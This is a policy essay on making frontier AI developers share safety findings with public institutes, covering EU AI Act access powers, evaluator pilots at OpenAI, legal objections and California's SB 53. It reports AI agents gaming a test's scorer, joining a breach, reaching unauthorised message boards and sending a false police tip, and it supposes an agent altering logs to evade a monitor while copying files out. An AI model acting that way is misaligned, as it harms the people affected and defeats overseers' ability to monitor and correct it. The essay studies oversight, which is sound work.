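Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to assess whether it is complying with the law. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline. Article 92 allows the office to evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent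 experts. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

Article 92 allows access through an application programming interface (API), which software uses to send prompts to a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention reasoning traces, checkpoints or logs, so a provider might dispute a demand for them. But the office could also seek records under Article 91. A provider that refuses access or gives misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

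These powers became enforceable only in August 2026, so they have little track record. They are better suited to investigating a suspicion than to checking every finding as it arrives, because the office must consult a board of member states before an evaluation and give reasons when it requests access. It is also unclear how far the powers extend to a model that a company uses only in-house and never places on the European market.

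### What outsiders saw after the Hugging Face breach

In August 2026, OpenAI allowed three outside researchers to study how its agents had behaved in the breach. Two came from METR and the third, Ryan Greenblatt, from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. OpenAI planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, and they spent six days on its premises. They received about 1,300 agent transcripts with the raw reasoning, talked to staff, and used OpenAI's models to help with the analysis. They took no payment. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces the opening of their report, includes a statement that OpenAI had made no redactions important to the conclusions other than those noted in the text.

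The reasoning traces let the researchers study why agents had joined the attack. Most often, the agents wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. They rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans. A log of network traffic would have shown the break-in but not these motives, which matter a great deal to anyone trying to prevent another attack.

OpenAI limited the inquiry to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI says that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and that the compromise of its infrastructure continued after 13 July, but the researchers could not investigate either. They also could not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had penetrated, or whether the planned repairs would help. OpenAI published its own report,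 which the researchers had not seen in advance and had no mandate to confirm.

The three outsiders also had no access to the internal model responsible for most of the activity. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the breach, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The outsiders had the transcripts, but without the model they could not restart one at a critical moment, or change the instructions to see whether the agents would still have attacked.

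The researchers were also short of time and "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", according to a passage quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They considered those agents much less reliable than human researchers. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken a small part in the attack. One analysis agent described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. An institute running a similar inquiry would face the same volume of text, so it would need either more people or an analysis model it had reason to trust.

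METR had already called for a more regular process in July, when it urged companies to log their agents' misbehaviour systematically and investigate the worst cases in depth, The Decoder reported. It wanted independent researchers to conduct or at least review those investigations, which were meant to establish what had motivated the agents and how training had produced those motives. Tracing the motives to training would require checkpoints and training records, which the August inquiry did not have.

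### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for weeks or months with access to its internal systems, so they can follow up on a surprising result without negotiating a new visit. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to admit independent evaluators with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

On 16 November OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies model behaviour) and Goodfire (a company that analyses models' internal workings). The terms below come from the assessors' announcements, chiefly Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and from OpenAI's statement, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

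| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected code, training data, reasoning traces, rewards and checkpoints | Agreed claims, models and periods only; OpenAI selects the staff it may interview |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts | Samples of that run's checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | One training run in the first phase |
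| Transluce (six weeks) | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | A handful of models, raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only in-house |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access", not further defined | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

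The pilots allow much more than sending prompts to a finished model. Apollo can query intermediate checkpoints, and METR can set its own priorities within its training run. OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unflattering. Transluce will publish which of its access requests OpenAI declined, so readers of its report will have some idea of what is missing. It will also give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

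Several researchers accused OpenAI of retreating from Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Transluce states that its access is not "employee-like". Thezvi welcomed the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily, but noted that none of the four would check whether the company follows its own safety rules. By early December, Apollo had also said that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety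 Pilot* (2026), and Nightingale's researchers thought the limits might prevent a definite answer.

None of the four assessors is a public body. In October an Australian parliamentary committee advised the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. As background, Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a web portal linked to the country's healthcare system in June, and that the breach did not become public until September. The committee also wanted security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia. This condition would give the government bargaining power only if developers wanted to train there.

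The nuclear industry offers a precedent for the public version. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, and its rules require plants to give them the same immediate access that regular employees have, subject to security and safety checks. The inspectors work for the regulator, so a plant cannot choose which of its staff they speak to. An AI institute would need similar authority from a legislature to place people inside a developer on those terms.

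On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline for American legislation that would make some of this compulsory. Its proposals include independent evaluators with "employee-like access", safety tests, and government authority to block unsafe models (Common Dreams, 2026). InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that government agencies or licensed private testers would run the tests, and that Anthropic already has evaluators working inside the company. The outline goes further than Anthropic's June *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which asked developers to hire at least one qualified evaluator to review their tests and risk reports, with governments helping to ensure that evaluators had enough access.

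The timing gave the outline some chance of becoming law, since Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expected the Democrats' takeover of Congress in January to change the prospects for regulation. But Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI doubted that Anthropic would lobby for the outline, because the only federal bill the company had promoted would have restricted the government's ability to block dangerous models. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project objected to case-by-case regulation. They argued that nobody can yet reliably determine how dangerous a model will become, so a company might carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Their objection applies to every kind of access, because even if an institute reproduces a developer's result, the test may be the wrong one.

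### Security, staff and goodwill

Developers worry that each outsider with access creates another way for a rival or a foreign government to steal a model or learn how it works. But most checks don't require the institute to hold a copy of the model. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, which left the weights on OpenAI's servers, and Transluce's staff will work in OpenAI's offices on equipment the company provides. An institute could even inspect weights and activations by sending its own code and researchers to the developer.

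A greater danger may come from the tests themselves. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which models went beyond the intended limits of a cybersecurity test. Such tests sometimes use versions with lowered safeguards to measure what the model can do. Developers' own test environments have failed too, as the Hugging Face breach showed, so excluding outside testers would not remove the risk. But an institute that runs these versions on its own systems has to contain them at least as well as the developer does, which takes money and specialist engineers.

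Public institutes have limited supplies of both. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, examined a proposed framework that would require a CAISI test before each release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the requirement's strength would depend on the agency's staffing and tools. The think tank also noted that, with only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment might be quicker than creating a new industry of private assessors. An institute could reduce its work by checking only the most serious reports and a random sample of the rest. It could also ask developers to pay for the computing power, as OpenAI is doing for Transluce. Unless the law fixed the amount, the developer's willingness to pay would then limit how many of those 3,000 runs the institute could do.

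Evaluators depend on developers for more than money. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted by thezvi, recalled outside auditors negotiating with the company over small improvements in access even after Altman's public promise. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report may reasonably fear that the next invitation will go to someone else. The public cannot tell whether that fear has softened a particular report, which damages trust even in evaluators who have resisted the pressure.

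A legal right of access would remove the threat of exclusion, though it might also make companies less forthcoming. A developer that cooperates voluntarily may point an evaluator to a revealing log the evaluator didn't know existed, but under compulsion it may supply only what the order describes. An institute could rely on voluntary agreements for routine testing and keep a power like Article 92 for cases in which a developer refuses. That power would also strengthen the institute's position in negotiating the agreements.

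Institutes can study open-weight models without the developer's consent, because anyone can download the weights. CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek this way in 2025. An institute can run such a model as many times as its budget allows, examine its activations and train it further. It can use what it learns to improve its methods and to check general claims, such as the claim that models behave better when they recognise a test.

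A public institute cannot use an open model to confirm what another company found in a closed one, because a different training process may have produced different behaviour. Published weights also don't normally come with training checkpoints or logs of what the model did inside the company. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, it trained versions of it to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user could achieve. METR (2025) reviewed those experiments and made 17 recommendations, but it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and within a deliberately narrow scope set by OpenAI. Although anyone could soon download the model, outsiders still needed OpenAI's cooperation to examine how the company had tested it.

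## The case against compulsory sharing

When METR reviewed OpenAI's experiments, OpenAI set the terms. Opponents of compulsory sharing think companies should keep most of that control. Many of their arguments come from lawsuits over pesticide data, drug prices, climate risk and AI training data, in which companies and trade associations mostly opposed publication. The same objections apply to confidential reports to a public institute, though they are often weaker.

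### Trade secrets

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems to publish high-level summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued to block the law as it took effect in January 2026. The company called it a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime that hands competitors a roadmap", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. A safety report could give away more than a data summary. If a developer explained in useful detail how it trained a model to stop deceiving its testers, a rival could copy the method.

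The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the drug industry's trade association, made a similar complaint about an Oregon law on drug prices. Its spokesman told Philomath News that "forcing manufacturers to disclose trade secrets without compensation is unconstitutional". He was referring to the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it.

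The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) is the leading case on whether safety data counts as such property. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental studies it submitted to EPA to register its pesticides. Congress then let EPA use one company's studies when it considered a competitor's application, and disclose much of the safety data to the public. A lower court thought this gave competitors "a free ride at Monsanto's expense" and blocked the provisions.

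The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property, but it lifted the block on EPA's programme. Whether EPA had taken Monsanto's property depended on what the law guaranteed when the company submitted each study. Before October 1972 the law did not address how EPA might use or disclose safety data, so Monsanto had no good reason to expect secrecy. From then until September 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets, and EPA might owe compensation if it used or disclosed the data in breach of that guarantee. After September 1978 the law specified what EPA could do with the data, and a company that applied for a registration accepted those terms. Even for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, Monsanto could claim money afterwards but could not stop the programme.

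An AI reporting law that states clearly who will see each report should therefore be fairly safe from legal challenge when it covers findings that developers make after it passes. Findings that a developer has already given a public institute under a promise of secrecy are more like Monsanto's studies from the middle period. The comparison is imperfect, because the Court stressed that Monsanto submitted its data voluntarily in exchange for the advantages of registration. American AI developers don't need a licence to sell a model, so a bare duty to report would give them nothing in return, and a court might be less willing to uphold it.

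More recent cases have also gone badly for companies. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected PhRMA's takings claim. The judge who partly dissented agreed on this point, because Oregon's trade secret laws had long contained a public interest exception and no company could reasonably expect absolute protection. In March 2026 a trial judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend AB 2013 while xAI's case continued. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, he accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's claims "generalized" because the company had not shown what was distinctive about its own data. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their training data summaries. The law also covers models released before it was passed, which Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge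 to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thinks could still help xAI's claim.

The best reply to the trade secret objection is to keep the reports confidential. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who partly dissented in Monsanto's case, thought that publishing even the oldest studies would be a taking, but she wanted more facts before deciding whether EPA's internal use of them was one too. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. According to Margoni and King (2026), it provides for sharing sensitive information confidentially with narrower audiences and publishing what the public needs to hold companies to account. Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets, and *Recital 167* says that everyone involved in applying the Act should respect confidentiality, which would include outside experts.

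Some lawyers think Article 78 of the AI Act protects companies too much. Gauci (2025), in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, objects that authorities may request only "strictly necessary" data, a term the Act doesn't define, while a company can claim a trade secret with little evidence. He would give companies 30 days to justify the claim, after which the regulator could examine the material in a secure facility. He cites a 2025 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit-scoring company could not decide for itself whether its method was a protected secret. That ruling concerned data protection law, so it doesn't settle what the AI Act allows. His concern is also less serious for frontier models, since the Commission can fine a provider that refuses to supply information.

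California's frontier AI law, SB 53, exempts incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use, and employees' reports from the state's Public Records Act, according to the text on Counsel Stack. Journalists and competitors therefore can't obtain them with a records request. Developers may also redact trade secrets from the documents they publish. But the exemption keeps the reports from outside researchers too, so the public depends on officials to notice and describe any patterns.

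### A store of dangerous findings

A collection of every frontier developer's most serious findings would interest criminals and foreign intelligence services as well as competitors. A report might include the prompts that defeat a model's filters, or explain how an agent got past a monitor. Each developer already holds such material about its own models, but a central store would let one intruder read everyone's.

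California's legislators took some account of this by requiring state officials to "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security before passing a report to other parts of government. This may limit the number of copies, but it does not protect the original.

McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, a collection of public reports of harm from AI, thinks governments should begin with AI security incidents because they have handled dangerous technical information before. His *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) cites the CVE system, a public catalogue of software flaws, and the practice of telling a software maker about a flaw before the public. However, a report of a weakness in an AI model could stay dangerous for longer than a report of a software flaw, because a software company can often release a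 patch within days, whereas an AI developer may need to retrain the model.

A reporting law could reduce the danger by requiring developers to submit less information. The institute needs to know which model was involved, what it did and how serious the problem is. The working prompts and full transcripts can stay with the developer, which would have to preserve them for the institute's staff to inspect.

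Keeping findings secret also creates security risks. If one developer finds that a simple trick disables its monitoring software, other developers using similar software remain exposed until someone tells them, and an attacker may find the trick without reading any report.

### What a candid report proves in court

A developer's lawyers may worry more about lawsuits than about spies. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. These facts, which an investigator needs to prevent the next failure, are also what a plaintiff or prosecutor needs to prove that the company was at fault.

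The dates in a disclosure can be enough to harm the developer. During testing in July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The company detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay. Nobody could have measured that delay if Anthropic had not disclosed the dates.

McGregor thinks fear of liability is the main reason companies don't share their records of harm. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about two thousand similar lawsuits were waiting. Developers have reason to fear that courts will treat AI systems as defective products too, and they may have to hand over any written account of harm in a lawsuit. Many companies therefore collect complaints and bug reports without calling them incidents. McGregor advises companies to have their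 own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to their liability. This may make products safer, but outsiders learn nothing from it.

The US government has refused to remove AI companies' liability. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the companies wanted a federal "liability shield" while their own staff warned of extinction. He called this "good business for them, bad business for the American people" (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face breach and said the companies could slow down whenever they liked.

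Bessent refused to excuse companies from paying for harm. A legislature could agree with him and still stop plaintiffs from using safety reports as evidence. Similarly, the FAA cannot use a pilot's ASRS report against the pilot, but it can prove the same violation from radar data. An AI law could bar the report from court and leave the logs, emails and witnesses available. This would not remove all the risk, because a plaintiff who had read the report would know which logs to demand, so the institute would also have to keep the report from plaintiffs.

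Kierans and colleagues reply that good records can protect a company. American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, even if the whole industry does something worse. In a 1932 case, a tugboat owner breached its duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver, although most tugboats had none. A voluntary safety standard can therefore carry legal weight, and a developer that documents how it followed one has a defence. Kierans and colleagues also cite research in which judges, attorneys and insurers confirmed that thorough governance records could considerably reduce a nuclear operator's exposure to liability. The argument works best for careful companies, because a developer that ignored a warning has good reason to fear its own records, whether or not it must share them.

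### Whether a duty to report discourages testing

Compulsory sharing could lead developers to run fewer tests, because a company cannot report a danger it never looked for. McGregor describes a similar problem with records of harm. He calls it a "perverse incentive structure" that the companies best able to understand AI failures are also the most reluctant to document them.

A duty to report could discourage companies from testing for flaws. Suppose a thorough test costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of finding a serious flaw, and fixing that flaw before release saves the company $30 million in repairs, lost customers and lawsuits. Without a duty to report, the test is worth $2 million on average: 10% of $30 million, less the $1 million it costs. A duty to report adds a further cost whenever the test finds the flaw, such as from a delayed release or bad publicity. If that cost exceeds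 $20 million, the company loses money on average by running the test.

| Cost of reporting the flaw | Average gain from running the test |
|---|---|
| None | $2 million |
| $5 million | $1.5 million |
| $25 million | −$0.5 million |
| $40 million | −$2 million |

The company stops testing once a report costs it more than $20 million. It would stop at a lower reporting cost if outsiders bore most of the harm, because finding the flaw would then save the company less than $30 million. This might be true of a flaw that helps someone make a weapon, because the victims would be strangers and might never trace the harm to the model.

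Developers would still do much of their testing if they had to share the results, however. They want to know how well a model breaks into networks partly because customers will pay for an agent that is good at security work. They also know that users will find many flaws within days of a release. The objection is strongest for tests that have no commercial use and look for behaviour that outsiders are unlikely to notice, such as attempts to avoid oversight by a model used only in-house.

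A duty to test, backed by a fine, can give a company a financial reason to test. If reporting costs $25 million, the company loses $0.5 million on average by testing. A one-in-ten chance of a $10 million fine for skipping the test would cost it $1 million on average, so it would test. It would also prefer a thorough test to a weak one, since finding the flaw still saves more than reporting it costs.

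If reporting the flaw costs $40 million, a legal duty can still make the company run a test, but the company would rather find nothing. It loses $2 million on average with the thorough test, but only $1.1 million with a weak test that costs the same and has a 1% chance of finding the flaw. The company would therefore choose the weak test, which complies with the law but reveals very little. To prevent this, someone outside the company has to choose the test, or the law has to make reporting cheaper, for example by keeping reports confidential.

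Pesticide law requires companies to produce test data before EPA will register a pesticide, which is why Monsanto spent $23.6 million on such data. The duty to report chemical risks, by contrast, covers only what a company already knows.

There is some evidence that regulated companies can meet their formal obligations and still avoid learning what they would rather not know. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath formal compliance. However, the finding doesn't isolate the effect of a reporting duty.

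### Too many reports or too few

If the law is vague about what must be reported, cautious companies can end up sending useless reports and bold ones none. Suppose it covers any "unexpected behaviour", and a developer runs a million agent tasks a day in-house. If the agent does something slightly outside its instructions in one task in 10,000, the developer would have to send 100 reports a day. Five such developers would send 500, and if each report took an hour to read, the institute would need more than 60 people to read them. Another developer could decide that everyone expects small deviations from agents, and send nothing.

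McGregor expects choosing terms and thresholds to be politically difficult. A House bill introduced in June 2026, H.R. 9333, tries to define the whole range of terms, from vulnerabilities and failure modes to accidents and catastrophes. He notes that the EU and California require reports of only the most serious cases, and that the infrastructure to collect and analyse AI incident data at scale doesn't yet exist.

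One reply is to treat serious and trivial events differently. A developer could report an escape from a test network at once and send a monthly count of minor deviations. Hoefer values near misses mainly because a large collection shows which failures recur and which safeguards catch them. For that purpose, a table of counts with a few examples may be more useful than thousands of narratives. The counts would also give the institute a baseline for questioning a developer that reported no deviations while its competitors reported thousands.

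### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and companies have used it to challenge disclosure laws, with some success. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) sets out the three tests that courts apply.

| Test | When it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
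| Strict scrutiny | The default when a law dictates what someone must say | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest; laws rarely survive |
| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech; courts disagree on how widely | The disclosure reasonably relates to a substantial interest and isn't unduly burdensome |

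Courts used to apply the third test to most factual disclosures, but a 2018 Supreme Court decision about pregnancy centres made it easier for companies to argue that a disclosure is controversial. The Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online services report on the risks their products posed to children, because it required businesses to "opine" on harmful content. Courts have also struck down cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger, and scientists disagree at least as much about the dangers of AI.

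In xAI's challenge to AB 2013, Judge Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny and declined to block the law, but he warned that the company might still win as the case developed. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling on appeal could undo other AI transparency laws. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026, and the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's position, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). As of 28 November, the court had not published a decision.

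Some free-speech advocates disagree with the company. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University filed a brief defending the law. In the institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, legal fellow Stephany Kim says that the companies building generative AI systems shouldn't also decide what the public may know about them.

Most of these disputes concern statements that a company must publish or that the state will publish for it. A confidential report to an institute is easier to defend as going no further than necessary, because it isn't published, but the First Amendment may still apply. Oregon's law on drug prices requires companies to report to a state agency, which then posts most of the information online. The Ninth Circuit upheld the reporting requirement in August 2025 under intermediate scrutiny. Judge Carlos Bea, dissenting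 on this point, would have applied strict scrutiny to the part about pricing strategy. PhRMA (2026) asked the Supreme Court to take the case, objecting that the majority had applied intermediate scrutiny to all "government reporting requirements". If PhRMA describes the ruling correctly, a state in the Ninth Circuit would have to justify requiring even confidential AI reports, but the requirement could probably survive intermediate scrutiny.

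Objections to compulsory reporting also depend on what companies must report. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups challenged two California climate laws, arguing that the laws forced companies to speak on controversial policy, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261 Implementation Halted* (2025). At the hearing in January 2026, the judges tried to distinguish standardised factual data from narratives that depend on a company's judgement, according to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument*. Late in 2026 the court was still blocking all of SB 261, which requires reports on climate-related financial risk, and part of SB 253, which covers emissions, according to Akin's *What's Next for SB 253 and SB 261?*.

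An AI reporting law would be safer if it followed that distinction. It could require developers to report facts, such as "the model switched off its monitor in three of 1,000 runs", without making them state opinions they might not hold, such as "the model poses a catastrophic risk". It could leave that judgment to the institute, which would lose little because it would want to form its own opinion anyway.

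### What opponents would do instead

Some opponents prefer voluntary exchange among companies. Aviation's ASIAS programme shows that competitors will pool sensitive data under the right terms, and the SAFE draft is meant to get AI companies to do the same. So far, the record in AI is poor. McGregor began work on his database in 2018 and expected companies and governments to contribute their own data. Eight years later, he writes, that network "has not materialized in the way we hoped". Companies can also stay out of a voluntary exchange, and those with the most to hide have the most reason to stay out.

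Insurance would give developers a financial reason to exchange findings. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, for the frontier developers. The insurer would enforce safety standards, pay for shared research and have members review one another's incidents. If five developers shared losses equally, a $10 billion claim against one of them would cost each $2 billion, so each would want to know how the others tested their models. A private insurer can also demand information as a condition of cover, without the constitutional difficulties a government faces.

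However, the insurer would owe its findings to its members, so a public institute might never see them. Members would also have to disclose their failures to their closest competitors, which brings back the trade secret problem. And no pool can cover every loss. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the US caps nuclear operators' liability for an accident at the insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues point out that this cap limits what the industry pays but not the harm. An AI insurer would likewise have little financial reason to worry about damage beyond what it could pay.

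Ordinary liability requires no new institution. Companies that expect to pay for harm have a reason to prevent it, and lawsuits can uncover what regulators miss, as the farmer's suit against DuPont did. But the company's findings emerged two decades after the blood tests, and only because the farmer's cattle were dying and he had a suspect next door. Trout and colleagues, who want insurance partly because they think liability won't be enough, add that courts are slow and that most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in an unreleased model has injured nobody, so nobody can sue it and get a court to open its files.

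## What AI laws and proposals require at the end of 2026

A reporting law can cover dangers that have not yet harmed anyone or led to a lawsuit. Two laws already require frontier developers to report to public bodies. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". The European Commission has been able to fine these providers since August 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The other measures under discussion, including the White House's demand for prompt disclosure, are requests, drafts and plans.

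| | California SB 53 | EU AI Act (systemic-risk models) | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Who must report | Frontier developer | Provider of the model | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
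| Reporting deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Regular reports | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments, normally quarterly | Model report at release, under the Code | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments, normally quarterly | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments, normally quarterly |
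| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; attorney general also receives incident reports |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from records requests | Officials must protect trade secrets | Exempt from records requests | Exempt from records requests |
| Enforcement | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only | Includes yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028 |
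| Does a public research institute see reports? | Only if the state forwards an incident report | No automatic right | Only if the office forwards a report or summary | Only if the state forwards an incident report |

### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It places extra duties on large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

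The findings at the start of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) justify prompt reporting as a way for the government to respond if models develop capabilities that threaten the public. But a dangerous new capability does not by itself trigger a report. Under the law's text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a developer must report only a critical safety incident, meaning one of four events:

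- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

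A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision; or evades the control of its developer or user.

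These definitions leave out some events that a reader might expect a safety law to cover. SB 53 does not require a developer to report the theft of a model's weights by a foreign intelligence service if nobody is hurt. If an agent escapes and spends a week inside a hospital's network without injuring anyone, the loss of control alone does not qualify as a reportable incident either.

The deception trigger is the only one that does not require harm. Suppose a developer's coding agent alters a log so that the company's monitor will not detect it copying files to an outside server. The agent has deceived its developer to get around a control, during a task that nobody designed to provoke deception. The company must still decide whether the episode demonstrates a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe, and the law does not define "materially increased". If the company decides that the copied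 files were trivial, it has nothing to report. It also does not have to report the same behavior in a test designed to bring out deception, however alarming the result.

Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. On the state's reporting form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The developer may send more information later, but the law doesn't require it to do so, to analyse the cause for the state, or to preserve the agent's logs.

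Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This is the part of SB 53 closest to a duty to report findings, because it applies even when no incident has occurred and covers models the public has never used. However, the state receives only the company's summary of its own assessment. If testers write 80 pages about an agent that disabled its monitor and the company summarizes them in two sentences, SB 53 gives officials no right to demand the full account.

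A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. The same maximum applies if it breaks its own published safety framework or makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, although the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model must report incidents but faces no penalty under SB 53 if it fails to.

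By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The law does not require the department to review the definition of a critical safety incident, which determines what developers must report.

The Office of Emergency Services may also let developers follow a federal reporting standard that it finds at least as strict as California's, including one in a guidance document. A developer that chooses the federal standard and then fails to meet it violates SB 53, so California could enforce voluntary federal guidance against companies that chose it.

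### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office.

The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not require catastrophic harm or a loss of control over the model.

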